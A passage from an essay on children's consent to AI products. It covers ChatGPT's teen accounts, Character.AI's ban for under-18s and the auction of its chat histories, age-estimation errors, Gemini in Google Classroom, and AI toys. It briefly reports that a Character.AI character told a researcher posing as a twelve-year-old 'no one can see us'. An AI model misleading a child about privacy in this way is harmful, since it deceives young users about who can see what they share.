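A linked parent also controls the setting. If Leo accepts the link because he is happy for his parents to get emergency alerts, he also gives up control over whether OpenAI trains on his chats, which has little to do with the alerts. To stop the training, he would have to end the link or persuade his parents to change the setting.

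Memory is also on by default, except in some regions. Josh Golin, the director of Fairplay, told Engadget that memory was among "the most attachment-driving design features" of ChatGPT, because a chatbot that remembers less about a user is less likely to form a relationship with them. Engadget's guide recommends that parents turn off both memory and training. This seems sensible, but Leo might want ChatGPT to remember which chemistry topics he finds hard, and parents who follow the advice without asking him would be making the same mistake as the company, though a more cautious one.

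OpenAI already has a better arrangement for one ChatGPT feature, which connects to a user's health data. A linked parent decides whether the feature is available, but the teenager still chooses which sources to connect and completes the permission steps. Either of them can therefore prevent the connection. If the parent turns the feature off, OpenAI deletes the health data it has synced. OpenAI could handle training and memory in the same way.

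### Character.AI after the ban

Leo's companion is more like Character.AI, where users talk to characters that they or other people have invented. If he gave his real age today, he could not have his evening conversations there. Fortune (2025) reported on 29 October that, after several lawsuits, the company would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day, then gradually less. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, and parents can get reports on their activity and time spent.

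The ban may well have been right, but a teenager who had talked to the same character for a year got less than four weeks' notice, and the company decided for him. Researchers who stop a study early still owe the children in it an explanation and a decent ending.

What happens to the old conversations is a more serious problem. Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Character.AI was bankrupt in October 2026. KBY Technologies' *Character.AI Auction of Private Chats* explains that the bankruptcy sale includes the private chat histories of millions of users. The auction was set for 1 December, and 42 attorneys general asked a court to stop it. Brinsa writes that one bidder offered $10 million for a package that includes the app and the chats, on terms that depend on moving the records without asking users again.

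A new owner is a material change by any reasonable standard, but users could not have been asked about this buyer at sign-up because nobody knew who it would be. They can only be asked at the time of the sale, and teenagers' conversations should be deleted by default. A boy who typed something about his family at thirteen may have forgotten it by fifteen, and he is unlikely to be following news of the bankruptcy.

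The characters themselves misled users about privacy. Brinsa quotes one that told a researcher posing as a twelve-year-old that "no one can see us", a remark that now appears in a public bankruptcy filing.

### When the software gets an age wrong

ChatGPT and Character.AI now estimate users' ages. The Welsh government's guide on Hwb, its education website, lists Character.AI's minimum age as 16 and warns that users can easily enter a false age.

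Character.AI's newer system first estimates users' ages from how they behave on the platform. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that anyone the system judged to be under 18 would move to the restricted version immediately and would have to prove their age to return, if necessary with a selfie or a government ID. An outside company, Persona, handles the age checks. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb described adults who had been warned about losing their chats but could not yet verify their age, because the company was introducing verification gradually.

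ChatGPT's age estimate can also change. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an account may move to the teenage version even if its owner has used the adult one before. The owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, also through Persona. A thirty-year-old moved by mistake will find this annoying, but she knows about the mistake and has good reason to correct it.

Mistaking a child for an adult is worse for children than the opposite mistake, and harder to correct. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly classifies Leo as 18. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, he and any linked parent get about a week's notice before his teenage protections switch off, the link ends and the alerts stop. His mother can't correct the error herself, because only Leo, as the account holder, can verify his age. He may not be able to correct it after the change either,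 because OpenAI doesn't show the verification option to accounts it has already identified as adult.

He probably won't want to. An adult whom the software treats as a child will complain, but a fourteen-year-old treated as an adult may be delighted, so a company that judges its system by complaints will hear about only the first kind of error. If a linked parent objects during the week's notice, OpenAI could leave Leo's protections on until someone has checked his age, and he wouldn't have to send anyone a selfie to keep them.

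### Gemini in Maya's classroom

A pupil can have an AI tutor without anyone at her school having chosen one. Google Classroom, which teachers use to set and collect work, has more than 150 million users. SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026) reports that on 10 August Google began switching on Gemini in Classroom, with a product bulletin describing the feature as "On by default for teachers and students of all ages." Until then, Google had switched it on automatically only for students aged 18 and over.

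If Maya's school used Google Classroom, she would have come back from the summer holidays and found a new tab for the Gemini chatbot. Her teacher might not have known about it much sooner. Derek Moore, the chief technology officer of the school district in Palo Alto, California, said of Google's frequent AI changes, "It feels like we're the last to know." Jiang (2026) reported in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that at the start of September schools were still deciding whether to permit the chatbot, though pupils in some of them were already using it.

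Google changed its mind after 85 days. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced new school controls along with Guided Learning, a Search and Classroom feature meant to encourage critical thinking. The controls will keep Gemini off for school accounts until an administrator turns it on, but Google had not set a date for this when it made the announcement. *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (CNA, 2026) reports that the change will start in the United States and then apply worldwide.

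However, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reports that schools that restrict Google's AI tools will also lose Google Search, which Google put behind the same kind of control. Pupils who try to use Search will see a message from their school, so they will probably blame the school.

Google has built AI answers into Search, which is a reason for linking the two. Common Sense Media had complained that no parent, administrator or student could turn these answers off. In its tests, the features completed all 180 homework assignments and failed in all five categories of severe harm. A school that wants no AI would not want this version of Search, but Google could offer schools one without AI, as it did for many years. Other search engines exist, so losing Google's would be more inconvenient than disastrous. Still, a review board would be unlikely to approve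 a study that let pupils use the school library only if they took part.

Turning the default off is an improvement, but it moves the decision from Google to an administrator who has probably never met Maya. EconoTimes' *Google Makes Search and Gemini Products Opt-In for K-12 Accounts* (2026) describes the change as putting classroom AI under school control. Whether Maya can refuse then depends on her teacher. If the teacher sets an exercise that uses Gemini, Maya can no longer refuse just by ignoring the tab.

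Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested the school version of Gemini in January, found that it has strong privacy protections. But Gemini treated a sixth-grader the same as a twelfth-grader, so a school that relied on Gemini to explain itself would be giving an eleven-year-old an explanation that might suit a seventeen-year-old.

### Toys with and without a button

A small child usually gets an AI toy as a present. An adult handles the accounts and permissions, and the child learns what the toy is by playing with it. No sign-up screen could make much difference to a three-year-old, so the toy's design has to serve the purpose that asking for assent serves with older children.

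In the U.S. PIRG tests described earlier, one toy listened only while the user held down a button. A child can use a button like that to agree and refuse repeatedly without understanding anything about data, by pressing it when she wants to talk and letting go when she has had enough. The toy that listened all the time had no such control. The one that kept recording for ten seconds after the user stopped speaking is in some ways more troubling, because a child could reasonably think that it had stopped when she did.

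A button can't help her decide where the recordings go or how long the company keeps them. Those decisions belong to her parents, and she should be able to revisit some of them when she is older. For example, a company could write to the family when she turns seven and offer to delete everything it has kept from before then.

### The six tests

The table scores four products against the standards from the research debate. "Not described" means that public accounts of the product don't mention the step, though the app may include it. Toys differ too much to share a column.

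| | Gemini at home, under 13 | ChatGPT for Teens | Character.AI, under 18 | Gemini at school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child is asked | No | About supervision only | No | No |
| The explanation fits the child's age | Partly | Not described | Not described | Left to the school |
| Somebody checks understanding | Not described | Not described | Not described | Left to the school |
| Refusal works without penalty | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | No |
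| Agreement is checked again | No | No | No | No |
| Leaving is easy and removes data | Partly | Partly | Doubtful | Not described |

ChatGPT partly asks for the child's agreement, because a teenager has to accept a parent's invitation or send one. But none of the four seems to explain what the AI is and then ask the child whether she wants to use it. A teenager who downloads an app has agreed only in the sense that Leo did when he tapped "I agree".

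**Explaining.** Gemini partly meets this requirement because it tells children that it is a computer, but it leaves the rest of the explanation to their parents. ChatGPT can tell teenagers which parental controls apply to their accounts, which is useful, but only if they think to ask.

Friedman's experiment suggests that even two questions to check understanding might help. A company may have tried this and found that it put people off. A teacher could still ask the questions for a school product, and would probably do it better than a screen with a child of Maya's age.

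**Refusing.** Gemini at home gets the only clear yes in the table, because Maya only has to leave the app alone. If her mother insisted that she use it, the answer would change. On ChatGPT, Leo can refuse supervision without losing anything, but once he accepts it, he can't opt out of model training himself. Character.AI's mark reflects the sale. A user who objected had to hear about the auction and act before it took place, so silence counted as agreement. At school, the penalty falls on the school first, and the pupil can't refuse unless her teacher lets her.

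**Asking again.** Google doesn't require a parent's approval when a child installs an update to an app, even if the update asks for more data or permissions. A drawing app that a parent approved could therefore become a chatbot without further approval. ChatGPT does better in one respect, because a teenager can end the link to a parent's account at any time. But a teenager who accepted the invitation at thirteen may have forgotten by sixteen that the link exists, so being able to end it doesn't replace being asked again.

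**Leaving.** Maya can delete her past activity from her Google account. If her mother wants to stop all further collection, Google tells her in its disclosure to delete the whole account, so Maya would lose her email and photos along with Gemini. Leo can unlink his account from his parents' in one step, but that doesn't undo any training on what he has already written. What happens to Character.AI chats depends largely on what the court allows and what a buyer does with them.

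ChatGPT is the only one of the four that asks the child anything, but it also trains on teenagers' conversations unless somebody objects. Common Sense Media says Google doesn't do this with the under-13 version of Gemini. Some families will care more about whether the child is asked and others about the training, so adding up the marks to pick a winner would be a mistake.

### The companies' case

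Companies could reply that some of these tests conflict with a child's privacy. Gemini for under-13s is an example. Google knows Maya's age from her supervised account, but Common Sense Media found that Gemini gives a five-year-old and a twelve-year-old the same answers. It also doesn't retain what a child has told it. That protects her privacy, but it means that Gemini can't fit an explanation to her age or take into account that the last one confused her. A product that checked her understanding every term would have to keep some record of what she understood.

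This is a drawback, though a small one if the company is careful. To explain something in simple words, Gemini needs only the information that the account belongs to a child aged eight to ten, which Google already has. It doesn't need Maya's name or history.

The privacy argument is stronger for teenagers. OpenAI doesn't give parents their children's transcripts, though many parents would have welcomed them, and this helps a teenager who wants to ask about something he can't discuss at home. Requiring a parent to approve every teenager's account would take this away from those whose parents would refuse. Letting teenagers unlink their accounts is risky, because a boy who is thinking of hurting himself can switch off the alerts, and his parents will learn only that he has done so. OpenAI seems to have decided that supervision a teenager can leave is better than supervision he evades with a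 second account. That is a reasonable choice, though nobody outside the company can tell yet whether it is working.

Every extra screen also drives away some users, who may go to a product with no questions and weaker protections. Friedman's experiment gives some support to the concern about losing users, since fewer boys finished the sign-up when it included questions. Ambrose argues that lawmakers are copying methods that already failed on social media, and that nearly a hundred state bills on chatbot safety could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard to comply with and still doesn't protect children. She also worries about cutting children off from tools that help them.

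Questions asking for a child's assent should be few and short, but companies already interrupt teenagers when they think it is worthwhile. For example, ChatGPT for Teens nudges users towards a study mode when it detects that they are trying to get it to do their homework. OpenAI could also have it ask them, once, whether the company may train on what they write.

The friction argument doesn't justify the defaults, because teenagers would face no extra screens or questions if training on their chats were off until they turned it on. OpenAI would have fewer conversations to train on, but it could try to reduce that loss by giving Leo a good reason to say yes.
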